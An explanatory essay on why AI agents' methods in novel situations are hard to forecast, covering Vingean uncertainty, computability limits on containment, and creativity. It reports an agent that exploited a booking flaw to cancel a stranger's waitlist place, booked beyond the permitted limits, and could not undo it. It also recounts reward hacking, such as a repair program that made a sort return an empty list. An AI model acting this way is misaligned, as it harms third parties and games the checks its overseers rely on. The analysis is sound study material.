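# Why the behaviour of capable AI agents in new situations is hard to predict

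## What it means to predict an agent's behaviour

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The people who build, buy and regulate agents want to know in advance what an agent will do, particularly when something prevents it from doing the task the way they expected. They can often estimate whether it will succeed and how it tends to react to trouble. Its specific actions are much harder to predict, especially when the agent is capable and the situation is unfamiliar.

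Earlier in 2026, a man the press calls Andrew asked OpenClaw, agent software he ran with Anthropic's Claude, to book classes at his gym. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* retells the story from a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Within minutes, the agent reported that it could book him in several weeks ahead, well past the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the system let customers cancel each other's reservations, that it had tried this on the first person on the list, and that Andrew was now third. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, Andrew asked the agent to put the person back, and it said it couldn't. He then had it write to the booking software's maker about the flaw.

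The evidence for all this is thin, so the case can illustrate a problem but not measure it. The story rests on the account of one user, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, accepted it, but some commenters on his post did not, partly because of that commercial interest. The maker of the booking software told the ABC only that it did not discuss specific security matters. Accounts also differ on the details. In some, the agent could book weeks ahead, and in others, months ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that the stranger lost a place in the class, although the messages it quotes are about the waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, published a notice the day after the ABC's report. The notice (ASD, 2026) also describes a removal from the waiting list, but it relies on the ABC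 and adds no independent confirmation.

This example also illustrates most of the terms used here. The agent's attempt to move Andrew up the list was one run, meaning one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first instruction until it stops. A run's transcript is the stored record of its messages, tool calls (the commands through which a model operates a tool), tool outputs and, where the developer keeps it, chain of thought. The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. The full class and its waiting list were an obstacle, meaning anything that blocks the route by which the designers expected the agent to reach its goal. It is hard to imagine that anyone had tested OpenClaw on a gym whose customers could cancel one another's bookings, so the agent was very probably in a novel situation, meaning one that neither training nor testing covered closely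 enough to show how the agent behaves in it.

### Four things to forecast

Someone forecasting Andrew's run before it began could have tried to predict the outcome, the kind of response, the rate of each kind or the exact method. Some of these are much harder to predict than others.

The outcome is how things stand at the end, in this case whether Andrew is higher on the list. If an agent has completed many similar tasks, it is easy to forecast that it will succeed, and the forecast is usually right. Near the limit of the agent's capability (the difficulty and length of the tasks it can complete), even the outcome can be close to a coin toss.

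The kind of response is a coarse description of what the agent does about an obstacle, such as retrying, reporting failure or breaking a rule to get through. At least one person had the kind right before the gym story appeared. Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard Kennedy School, wrote that he had been using this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks. In the version he gave to the news agency Anadolu, a flight is full and an AI breaks into the airline's database to get its user a seat. ASD's guidance on agents also warns of this kind of response, in which shortcuts technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user meant. ASD calls this specification gaming. A closely related term is reward hacking, which means obtaining a high score by a method that the people who set the score did not intend.

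A hypothetical doesn't include a rate, though, which is how often each kind of response occurs over many runs. Estimating a rate takes repeated runs under similar conditions, and Andrew's story is a single run. If he had given the same request to a hundred fresh copies of the agent, ninety of them might have cancelled somebody's reservation, or only one, and nothing in the press accounts helps to determine which is more likely.

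The method is the particular sequence of actions an agent takes to pursue its goal. Here it included discovering that the booking system lacked a check and trying this out on a real customer. Someone who expected the agent to break a rule could easily have failed to foresee these actions. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) makes the same distinction between goal and method about a series of incidents that summer: "humans defined the objective while the agents improvised the means".

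Whether a description names a kind of behaviour or a method depends partly on how detailed it is. "Breaks a rule" is a broad description, "cancels another customer's reservation" is more specific, and the full series of tool calls is the most specific. Each added detail narrows the set of possible runs that fit the description, so the probability a forecaster can justify either falls or stays the same.

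Given enough records of similar runs, people can often forecast the outcome, the kind of behaviour and its rate, though they should expect the rate to hold only as far as the new situation resembles the recorded ones. They usually cannot predict the exact method unless the possibilities are few. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, but grants that people can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe line by line. An agent with a web browser has far more options. When the agent is also more capable than the observer, being confident about the result but unsure of the next action is called Vingean uncertainty.

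How much the missing part matters depends on what the forecast is for. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where other users may be involved. A user can take that precaution knowing only the kind of behaviour to expect, and it would have caught the cancellation even if nobody had thought of cancellations beforehand. A user who instead gives the agent a list of forbidden actions needs to know the methods it might use. Andrew would have had to forbid something he did not know was possible.

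### Measuring surprise

Information theory offers a simple measure of how far an event departs from a forecast. If the forecaster gave the event probability p, the surprise when it happens is

surprise = −log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. An event that was certain carries 0 bits, a fair coin landing heads carries 1, and every halving of the probability adds one more.

Take a forecaster who considers an agent that has just met an obstacle, and who divides the possibilities as follows.

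| What the blocked agent does | Forecast | Surprise if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | 60% | 0.74 bits |
| Reports failure | 25% | 2.00 bits |
| Asks permission | 10% | 3.32 bits |
| Takes a known alternative | 4% | 4.64 bits |
| Something else | 1% | 6.64 bits |

The last row is an unusual kind of forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated when events they give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Over 1,000 independent runs, "something else" should therefore happen about ten times, and any count from roughly 4 to 16 would be compatible with the forecast. The forecaster can pass this test without being able to describe any of those runs beforehand, and each run may involve a different method. They only need a sound estimate of how often agents do things that are missing from the list, which past experience with similar lists can provide.

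The surprise at a specific method is the surprise at its category plus the surprise at the method within that category. Suppose the forecaster could list 1,000 methods under "something else" and thought them all equally likely. Each would have a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the surprise at seeing any one of them would be 6.64 + 9.97 = 16.61 bits. A real forecaster has no such list and so cannot calculate the second term. Renaming the row "breaks a rule" would improve the forecast of the category but make the method no easier to predict.

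The 1% for "something else" is hard to check, because a hundred runs would still leave a 37% chance of seeing no such case. It is also easy to neglect. The average surprise over the whole table, weighting each row by its probability, is 1.53 bits, and "something else" contributes 0.07 of that, so a forecaster scored on the average has almost no reason to work on that row. But bits measure how improbable an event was and take no account of harm. If the story is true, a response of this uncommon sort made a stranger lose their place in the queue.

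### Randomness, opacity and new abilities

The argument over whether machines can do anything unforeseen began before there were working computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In *Note G*, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered a variant of this claim, that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines surprised him very often, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect. He blamed the opposite view on the fallacy that whoever knows a fact at once knows all its consequences. In *Some Moral and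 Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, could beat its programmer. He warned that learning machines could develop "unforeseen strategies" and that people might understand these only long after the machine had finished its task.

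In *What got lost in translation*, Delacroix objects that Turing replaced Lovelace's question about originality with one about surprise. Rainbows also surprise people, but nobody calls them original. The objection seems right as a reading of Lovelace, but the change doesn't matter for forecasting. Someone who failed to foresee that an agent would cancel a reservation is equally wrong whether the agent originated the idea or recombined things from its training data.

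Turing's paper also helps distinguish unpredictability from randomness, which people often confuse with it. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took in a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. The difficulty lay in working out the rule from the replies, and he did not present it as a matter of chance. Much about a random process can still be predictable. Turing imagined a digital computer imitating an analogue machine that gives slightly inexact answers. Asked for the value of π, it could pick 3.14 with probability 0.55, 3.13 with 0.15, and so on for values from 3.12 to 3.16. Anyone can forecast the sort of answer it will give and how often each will appear, though not which will come next.

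Another of his examples shows that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. A program searches for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 qualifies, so a program that tries numbers at random until one fits will end at 81, but nobody can predict the order in which it will try the others. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, which is one reason why two runs of the same task can diverge. Removing this randomness would make a run easier to repeat, but it would not let anyone predict what the agent would do the first time.

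The other is opacity, which means not knowing how a model computes its answer. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent, much as people predict one another. Opacity therefore does not rule out forecasts. A program can also be hard to predict when its workings are known. The designer of Wiener's checkers program had chosen every factor it could consider, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and the program still found tactics that its opponents had not foreseen. Better knowledge of a model's internals may well improve forecasts, but it is not necessary for a useful forecast or sufficient for an exact one.

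People can also be surprised by what a new model is able to do, which is different from being surprised by how it uses an ability they already knew about. Andrew may not have known that the agent could find a flaw in the booking software, and even a user who did know might not have expected it to try the flaw out on a stranger. Delacroix finds the same distinction in the reaction to AlphaGo, the program that surprised Go experts in 2016 with a play now known as move 37. The general public could not judge the move, but they were surprised that a machine could surprise the experts. The experts were surprised by the move itself. They knew it was one of many legal moves, but none of them had anticipated its value.

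## Why a weaker predictor cannot name a stronger agent's moves

A Go expert who expected move 37 before AlphaGo played it would have had to see why the move was good, and could then have played it too. Likewise, in any contest of skill, an observer who could always predict a stronger player's next move could use those moves in their own games and would be just as strong. A weaker observer therefore can't always predict what a stronger player will do.

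The idea comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and when he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent him a rejection letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers face this problem whenever they imagine minds greater than their own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account and applies it to AI. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI.)

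Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If its programmers had been able to work out its moves in their heads, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. Likewise, people who approve an agent more capable than they are have to do so without knowing exactly what it will do.

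### Sure of the result, unsure of the move

Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win. As it became stronger, they could be more confident that it would succeed, even though its next move became harder for them to predict. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty, and a rough calculation can estimate both the confidence and the difficulty.

Take a club player rated 1,800 who faces a grandmaster rated 2,600. The Elo system rates players from their past results. A player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score of

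E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. With D = 800, the grandmaster's expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

Suppose the club player guesses each of the grandmaster's moves just before it is played, and is right 45% of the time, an assumed figure. Chess researchers measure a related figure, the move-matching rate, which *Four Data Science Curveballs* defines as how often a player chooses the move that a chess engine lists first. But this rate reflects how well a player finds good moves, rather than how well they guess another person's. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting 40 in a row right is 0.45 to the power of 40, or about 1 in 10^14, and even a much better guesser would usually fail.

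| Single moves guessed correctly | Chance of guessing 40 in a row |
|---|---|
| 45% | 1 in 74 trillion |
| 70% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 90% | 1 in 68 |
| 98.3% | 1 in 2 |

Treating the guesses as independent is a simplification. Some moves are forced and easy to guess, while hard positions tend to come in runs, so the true chances could be higher or lower. This matters little because the moves are so much harder to predict than the result. If there were no draws, a win for the grandmaster would carry 0.014 bits of surprise, whereas 40 correct guesses would carry 46 bits. The club player's success rate is also fairly easy to forecast. Under the same assumptions, they will guess 18 of the 40 moves on average, and between 12 and 24 in about 19 games out of 20.

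Vingean uncertainty differs from ordinary uncertainty about a noisy process. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. In every position, a forecaster gives a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with exactly those probabilities. The forecaster's prediction for the next move is then the same whichever program is playing, yet the forecaster should expect to lose to Deep Blue and could well beat RandomBlue.

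Suppose that on every turn the forecaster leaves a 2% chance for moves that look like blunders, because Deep Blue may have seen something they missed. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the forecaster's probabilities, will then play at least one of these moves in 55% of 40-move games, usually for no good reason. Deep Blue plays one only if it rates the move above every alternative. An unlikely move from Deep Blue should therefore make the forecaster more pessimistic about the game, while the same move from RandomBlue should make them more optimistic. Someone who could work out all the consequences of their beliefs would not need to predict the moves and the result separately, but, as Turing pointed out, people can know a fact without knowing what follows from it.

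Current AI agents resemble both programs to some extent. They choose actions in pursuit of a goal, but they also choose words partly at random and make mistakes. When an agent does something strange, an observer can't assume that it has found a clever solution. That explanation is more plausible the more reliably the agent has succeeded at similar tasks.

### Simple games and rich domains

The argument fails in a domain as simple as tic-tac-toe. Many people can play the game perfectly, so no program, however intelligent, can do better than draw against them. An observer may still not know which opening move the program will play, since all nine lead to a draw if both sides play well. But the observer can work out what follows from each one.

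Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable, relative to an observer and a domain, when the observer can't hold all of the agent's possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might play. The same program is containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't knock over the board. The user of an agent with a web browser and an email account can't rule out actions in the wider world in this way. Yudkowsky adds that even a game-playing program runs on a computer in the real world, so an observer can rely on the simplicity of the game only if the program has no way to affect anything else.

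Superior intelligence is the classic cause of uncontainability, but not the only one. An agent that is less competent than a person overall can still surprise them if it searches options that people seldom consider. Yudkowsky suggests that most anecdotes about AI doing surprising things are of this kind. An agent's use of an unforeseen method is therefore weak evidence that it was more capable than the people watching it.

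In the stronger form, a strongly uncontainable agent uses facts the observer doesn't know, and the observer wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to somebody in the 11th century. They would understand cooling a house with river water, but they wouldn't know the physics that makes the machine work. In the gym case, Andrew hadn't thought of cancelling a stranger's reservation, but he needed no new science to understand the idea when the agent described it. A person who reviewed the agent's plan beforehand could have understood it too. Reviewing the plan would help much less with a strongly uncontainable agent.

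### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's idea into a short proof. His claim is that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof has five steps:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that a person could accurately predict its decisions.
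3. This person could then make the same decisions.
4. Making the same decisions would make the person as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The definition limits the proof to a system that is smarter than everybody. This excludes an agent that is better than its user at programming but no better at judging what other people will object to. The reasoning might still apply within programming, but it gives no reason to think the user will be worse than the agent at foreseeing objections.

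The proof also refutes only a very strong assumption, that the person can predict all of the system's decisions, or at least all those that make it superior. Refuting this doesn't show how many decisions the person can predict. A club player could guess 39 of a grandmaster's 40 moves without contradicting the proof, if the remaining move was the one that won the game. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that his result limits how well statistical prediction can do but doesn't rule out predictions that are better than random.

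A person who can predict an agent's decision can make the same decision themselves only if the prediction arrives in time. An analyst who needs a month to work out what a program will do in three minutes can predict its move, but couldn't play against it under the same conditions. The person must also see that the predicted move is better than their own. A commenter on the blog post *more on predicting agents* imagines two people, one who favours teamwork and one who favours independence. Each can predict what the other will do but considers their own approach better and sticks to it, so one of them may do worse despite predicting perfectly.

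The most doubtful step is the claim that making the same decisions requires the same intelligence. A chess player who secretly receives an engine's moves plays as well as the engine without understanding why the moves are good. Cheating investigators depend on this difference between playing good moves and understanding them. *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection* lists among its questions whether a performance is really by the person who appears to have produced it.

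An observer with a copy of the agent can run it and see what it does. A reader of Arbital's article on the principle raised a version of this objection, pointing out that a person could in theory carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In practice, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working at one position a minute would need around 380 years to reproduce one second of its calculations, while another Deep Blue could do it in one second.

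A defender of the proof can reply that the predictor is now the person and the copy together, and that the pair is as capable as the agent. The argument then holds only for people working without such help. Arbital states this condition, limiting the principle to prediction "without machine aid". Developers do have machine aid, and they test copies of their models before release. But a copy reveals the original's exact actions only if it receives the same inputs and random choices, including the replies of every website and person the original deals with. If the conditions are merely similar, running a copy allows only statistical prediction.

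An unaided person can't reliably name every move of an agent that is better than they are at a sufficiently complicated task. Yampolskiy proposes a rule of thumb that surprise should grow in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the predictor. He reports no measurements to support this, and tic-tac-toe is a clear exception.

### A version based on world models

Another version of the argument aims to show that prediction becomes gradually harder as agents improve, rather than impossible at some high level. It uses the concepts of reinforcement learning, a method of training in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent has a model of its environment, which it uses to estimate what each action would lead to. It also has a policy, π, which is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a situation s under that policy is the reward the agent can expect from then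 on:

v_π(s) = E[R′ + γ·v_π(s′)]

Here R′ is the next reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An agent that plans well looks for the policy with the highest value.

According to this argument, an observer must know an agent's situation, its model and the values it calculates to predict its actions. More intelligent agents have more accurate models of their environment, so an observer with a less accurate model would have to reproduce the results of a more accurate one, which is supposed to be a contradiction. One possible objection is that the observer's model could be less accurate but faster to run. The reply is that training also pushes agents towards speed, and that artificial neural networks already work much faster than people.

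Prediction tends to become harder as an agent becomes more capable, but a weaker observer can still predict the agent's choice if both rank the same option first. Suppose the agent estimates that one route will succeed 80% of the time and another 30%, while a badly informed observer estimates 60% and 50%. The observer is wrong about both routes but still predicts the right choice. Its errors matter when the options are close, or when the agent has found an option the observer has not considered.

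An observer can also know an agent better than its environment. Someone who has watched a grandmaster open a hundred games with the same move can predict the next opening without understanding the move. *more on predicting agents* separates these two kinds of knowledge with a toy example in which an agent's actions follow a polynomial of degree k and a predictor fits polynomials of degree j to what it has observed. With enough observations, the predictor can succeed perfectly if j is at least k, but it will usually fail if j is smaller. The predictor has to be able to represent the agent, but it doesn't have to be good at the agent's task.

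The comments on that post include two more reasons not to equate unpredictability with intelligence. A true random number generator is harder to predict than any thinking being and has no intelligence. And a child asked for 2 + 2 might answer "green", while an adult is much more predictable because they have learned the right answer. Greater capability makes an agent easier to predict wherever there is one right answer and the observer knows it. Agents do plenty of work like this, such as adding columns of figures. Vinge's argument applies to the rest of their work, where there are many ways to succeed and the observer doesn't know the best one.

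### What confidence in the result depends on

The Elo forecast relies on past results, which are a good guide because rated players nearly always try to win. A grandmaster who lets a niece win will make the 0.99 forecast wrong, and their skill will help them make the loss look real. To be confident about the result, an observer has to know what the agent is trying to do as well as how capable it is.

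Doubt about an agent's goal can easily outweigh confidence in its ability. Suppose an observer is 99% sure that an agent will achieve whatever it aims at, but only 80% sure that it is aiming at what its user wants. The chance that it aims at what the user wants and achieves it is then 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79%. Other goals might produce the same result by accident, raising the figure a little. Making the agent more capable could add at most one percentage point, because nearly all of the remaining doubt is about the goal.

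Users usually know what goal they gave a current agent, but they haven't told it everything they care about. Andrew presumably wanted other customers to keep their places on the waiting list, but his request didn't mention them. A user can therefore be confident that an agent will achieve the stated goal without being confident about the side effects. Yampolskiy goes further, claiming that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that most are unsafe. He doesn't show how to count them, and an agent doesn't choose among them at random. But he is right that real goals are often vague, as in his example of an instruction to make the world better.

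An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can try to infer it. Arbital suggests finding a compact description of what the agent's past actions have led to, treating that as the goal, and predicting that future actions will lead to similar results. This works best in familiar situations. If an agent has always completed bookings by the permitted route, its record fits both "complete the booking" and "complete the booking without breaking the rules". The agent's behaviour would show which goal it has only if it met an obstacle on the permitted route, and forecasts matter most in situations like this.

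Some predictions about an agent require very little knowledge of its goal. Arbital gives the example of a huge alien machine. Superconducting cables in it would suggest that it moves electrical power efficiently, even if nobody could tell what the power was for. Many different goals require energy, information or money, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. An observer may therefore be surer that an agent will seek these things than of what it will do with them. Instrumental convergence is a better guide to the kind of behaviour than to the method, so an observer might expect an agent to look for more information without knowing where it will look.

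The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar reasoning to dispute Vinge's claim that the future after superintelligence is unknowable. Yampolskiy reports that Bostrom expected competing superintelligences to follow economic rationality in some respects, and thought people might narrow the possible futures to a small number, one for each set of values the builders were likely to have. Narrowing them this way would help only if the builders gave their systems the values they intended. The physicist Michael Nielsen made the safer proposal of excluding whatever the laws of physics forbid. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, similarly names two things he believes no machine can do, however intelligent: transcend the laws of physics, and compute something that no ordinary computer could compute even with unlimited time and memory. Such exclusions are reliable,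 but they leave an enormous range of possible actions.

### What computability theory rules out

Everything so far concerns an observer weaker than the agent. Some researchers have used results about what computers can't calculate to argue for a limit that would apply to every observer. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applied it to its own code and then did the opposite of the prediction. In 1953 Henry Rice generalised this to other properties of what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

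*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a given program with a given input would harm humans. For any program T and any input, one could write a new program that runs T on that input in isolation and then, if T halts, does something harmful. The new program harms humans if and only if T halts, so the harm-checking procedure would also determine whether T halts. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input. The harm-checking procedure therefore cannot exist, and Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

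The proof is sound, but it concerns a procedure that has to work for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, points out that similar reasoning would seem to make all programs unpredictable. Yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Engineers study particular programs, and they have proved, for example, that an operating system was correctly implemented.

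Alfonseca and colleagues give an example that has since shown that people can solve particular instances of a problem with no general solution. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before halting, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the record holder among programs with five internal states halted after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 rival programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases and confirmed that the record holder was the five-state busy beaver.

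Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to particular programs and replied that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended, works only for restricted programs and inputs. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Their reply has some merit, because an agent that can write and run code can run whatever program somebody gives it, so even for one fixed agent, no procedure can give the right answer for every possible input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) goes further and argues that computability and logic prevent people from verifying even a fixed general AI.

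Real runs are finite, however, so predicting them is not strictly impossible. *Rice's theorem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, notes that anybody can check whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. In the same way, somebody with a copy of an agent and all of its inputs could check whether it does something harmful in its first thousand steps. In practice, they don't have the inputs in advance, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

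Rice's theorem also covers only what a program computes, and Fox argues that containment depends partly on how the program computes it. For example, a program could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer, but anyone watching the memory would have learned the secret. Fox concludes that the theorem doesn't settle whether a general procedure for checking containment exists, although he suspects that none does. How far his objection applies to AI agents depends on what counts as output. It is reasonable to count their tool calls, since these affect other people and systems, and the theorem would then cover harm done through tool calls.

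These results don't explain why more capable agents should be harder to predict. The theorem applies equally to strong and weak observers, and the programs on which a general procedure fails needn't be intelligent. An observer can face the capability gap without facing the limits of computation, or the reverse.

Neither obstacle prevents people from guaranteeing something about all of an agent's actions without knowing which it will take. A programmer who can't foresee a chess program's moves can still make sure that they are all legal. Yampolskiy's proof therefore doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose a way to guarantee alignment. They accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but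 argue that developers could construct aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. Developers would then have to build agents very differently from current language models, which they train on data.

A less ambitious option is a checker that stops every harmful program but also many harmless ones. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because they require a containment procedure to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The approval step that would have caught Andrew's cancellation works this way, since it also holds up harmless changes.

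## Why inventive solutions are hard to list in advance

An agent can find a method that none of the people watching it thought of, even if it is no more capable than they are. Most tasks allow far more methods than anyone can examine, and people often can't tell whether a method works until somebody tries it. Both difficulties are greatest for methods that people call creative.

### What makes a method creative

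*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. An idea is novel if it is new to whoever has it, even if other people had it first.

Boden describes three ways of producing such ideas. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means searching within an accepted style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory of chemistry, for things that its rules allow. Transformational creativity means changing one of those rules. Friedrich von Kekulé, for example, had to drop the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring. Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, because even a trivial change to a rule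 makes something new possible.

To tell whether an agent has explored within the rules or changed them, an observer also has to know what the rules are, and can be wrong about this. Andrew probably assumed that gym customers could cancel only their own bookings. The agent's method would have looked to him like a change to the rules, but it was exploration, because the software had always allowed it.

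In 2009, Boden thought that combining ideas was the hardest of the three forms of creativity for computers. A program could easily keep producing new combinations, but it lacked the general knowledge to pick out the interesting ones. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge from text. Carrigan judged in *Which of the three forms of creativity is GAI capable of?* (2024) that chatbots could already combine ideas with more range and speed than people, but were far worse at exploring. This was one writer's impression of models that are now old.

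The psychologist Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, gives a formula for how creative an idea is:

c = (1 − p)u(1 − v)

All three quantities run from 0 to 1 and describe the idea from its creator's point of view. The first, p, is the probability that the idea occurs to the creator when work on the problem begins. It is close to 1 if the idea comes to mind at once and 0 if it doesn't come up in the first session, so 1 − p measures originality. The second, u, is how useful the idea turns out to be as a solution. The third, v, is how well the creator knew this usefulness beforehand, so 1 − v measures surprise.

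In Simonton's example, an idea was unlikely to be its creator's first idea (p = 0.2), it meets most of the requirements (u = 0.8), and its creator had only a hunch that it would work (v = 0.5). Its creativity is (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.32. Solving an equation by a standard procedure scores close to 0, because the solver already knows that the procedure works. A perpetual motion machine scores exactly 0, however ingenious it is, because it is useless.

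When little is known in advance about an idea's value, somebody has to test it to find out whether it works. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, argues that it follows directly from his definition of creativity that being creative involves generating ideas without knowing their value and keeping the ones that succeed. This makes forecasting harder, because an agent that listed its likely methods at the start of a run would probably leave out its most creative one. At that point, the method is improbable and the agent doesn't know that it works.

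### Whether observers are surprised too

Simonton's formula describes how surprising an idea is to its creator. Observers will be equally surprised only if they started with similar expectations, and expectations can differ even between people. *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations* notes that people who experience the same idea differently can disagree about how creative it is.

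Move 37, played by Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, is an example of a solution that would have been hard to list in advance. AlphaGo had one neural network that proposed moves and another that predicted the winner. Google DeepMind first trained it on thousands of expert games, then had it play against versions of itself. Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. A Go player typically has about 200 moves to choose from (Banks, 2016, *Go wins for Google AI program*), so a person was about 50 times less likely to play this move than somebody picking at random.

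Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have scored very highly in AlphaGo's search to outweigh its low initial probability of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned from human games, so it makes sense that its expectations at the start of the search resembled those of the experts. Its assessment changed when it looked ahead and found that the move was good. People also find moves like this. Google gives the same odds for a move by AlphaGo's opponent, Lee Sedol, in the only game he won.

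### Searching for a high score

Many programs start without human examples, so their solutions need not match what people expect. One kind imitates biological evolution. It starts with random candidates, such as designs for a walking robot, and scores each one. It then discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and scores the copies. After many rounds, this can produce designs that no person proposed. The programmer supplies only the scoring method, and the program keeps any design that scores well, whether or not it is what the programmer had in mind.

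*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects stories from researchers who used digital evolution. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across land, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motions, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, which gave them a high speed for as long as the test lasted.

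Peter Krcah had a similar experience when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, which ruled out the towers. But this produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which scored well by toppling head first instead of jumping, so that the foot of the pole swung into the air.

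In other cases, researchers left knowledge out of the score because it seemed too obvious to include. A search for better lenses doubled the performance of the best known designs, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A software repair program was supposed to fix a faulty sorting program, and its tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. It made the sorting program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. The sorting case is an example of reward hacking, and Lehman and colleagues think that mismatches between what researchers wanted and what they scored are probably the most common source of surprise in their field.

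These stories show that such surprises happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, all sent in because something unexpected had happened. Readers may also underestimate how surprising the results were, since events tend to seem more predictable once people know they happened. For example, falling over seems an obvious way to gain speed in hindsight, but Sims apparently didn't foresee it when he wrote the score.

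Reinforcement learning also searches for a high score, by making actions more likely when they lead to reward. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) used it to train two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, there were no other rewards, so the agents were not rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

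After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to get in after another 75 million games, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to drag the ramps away and lock them. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

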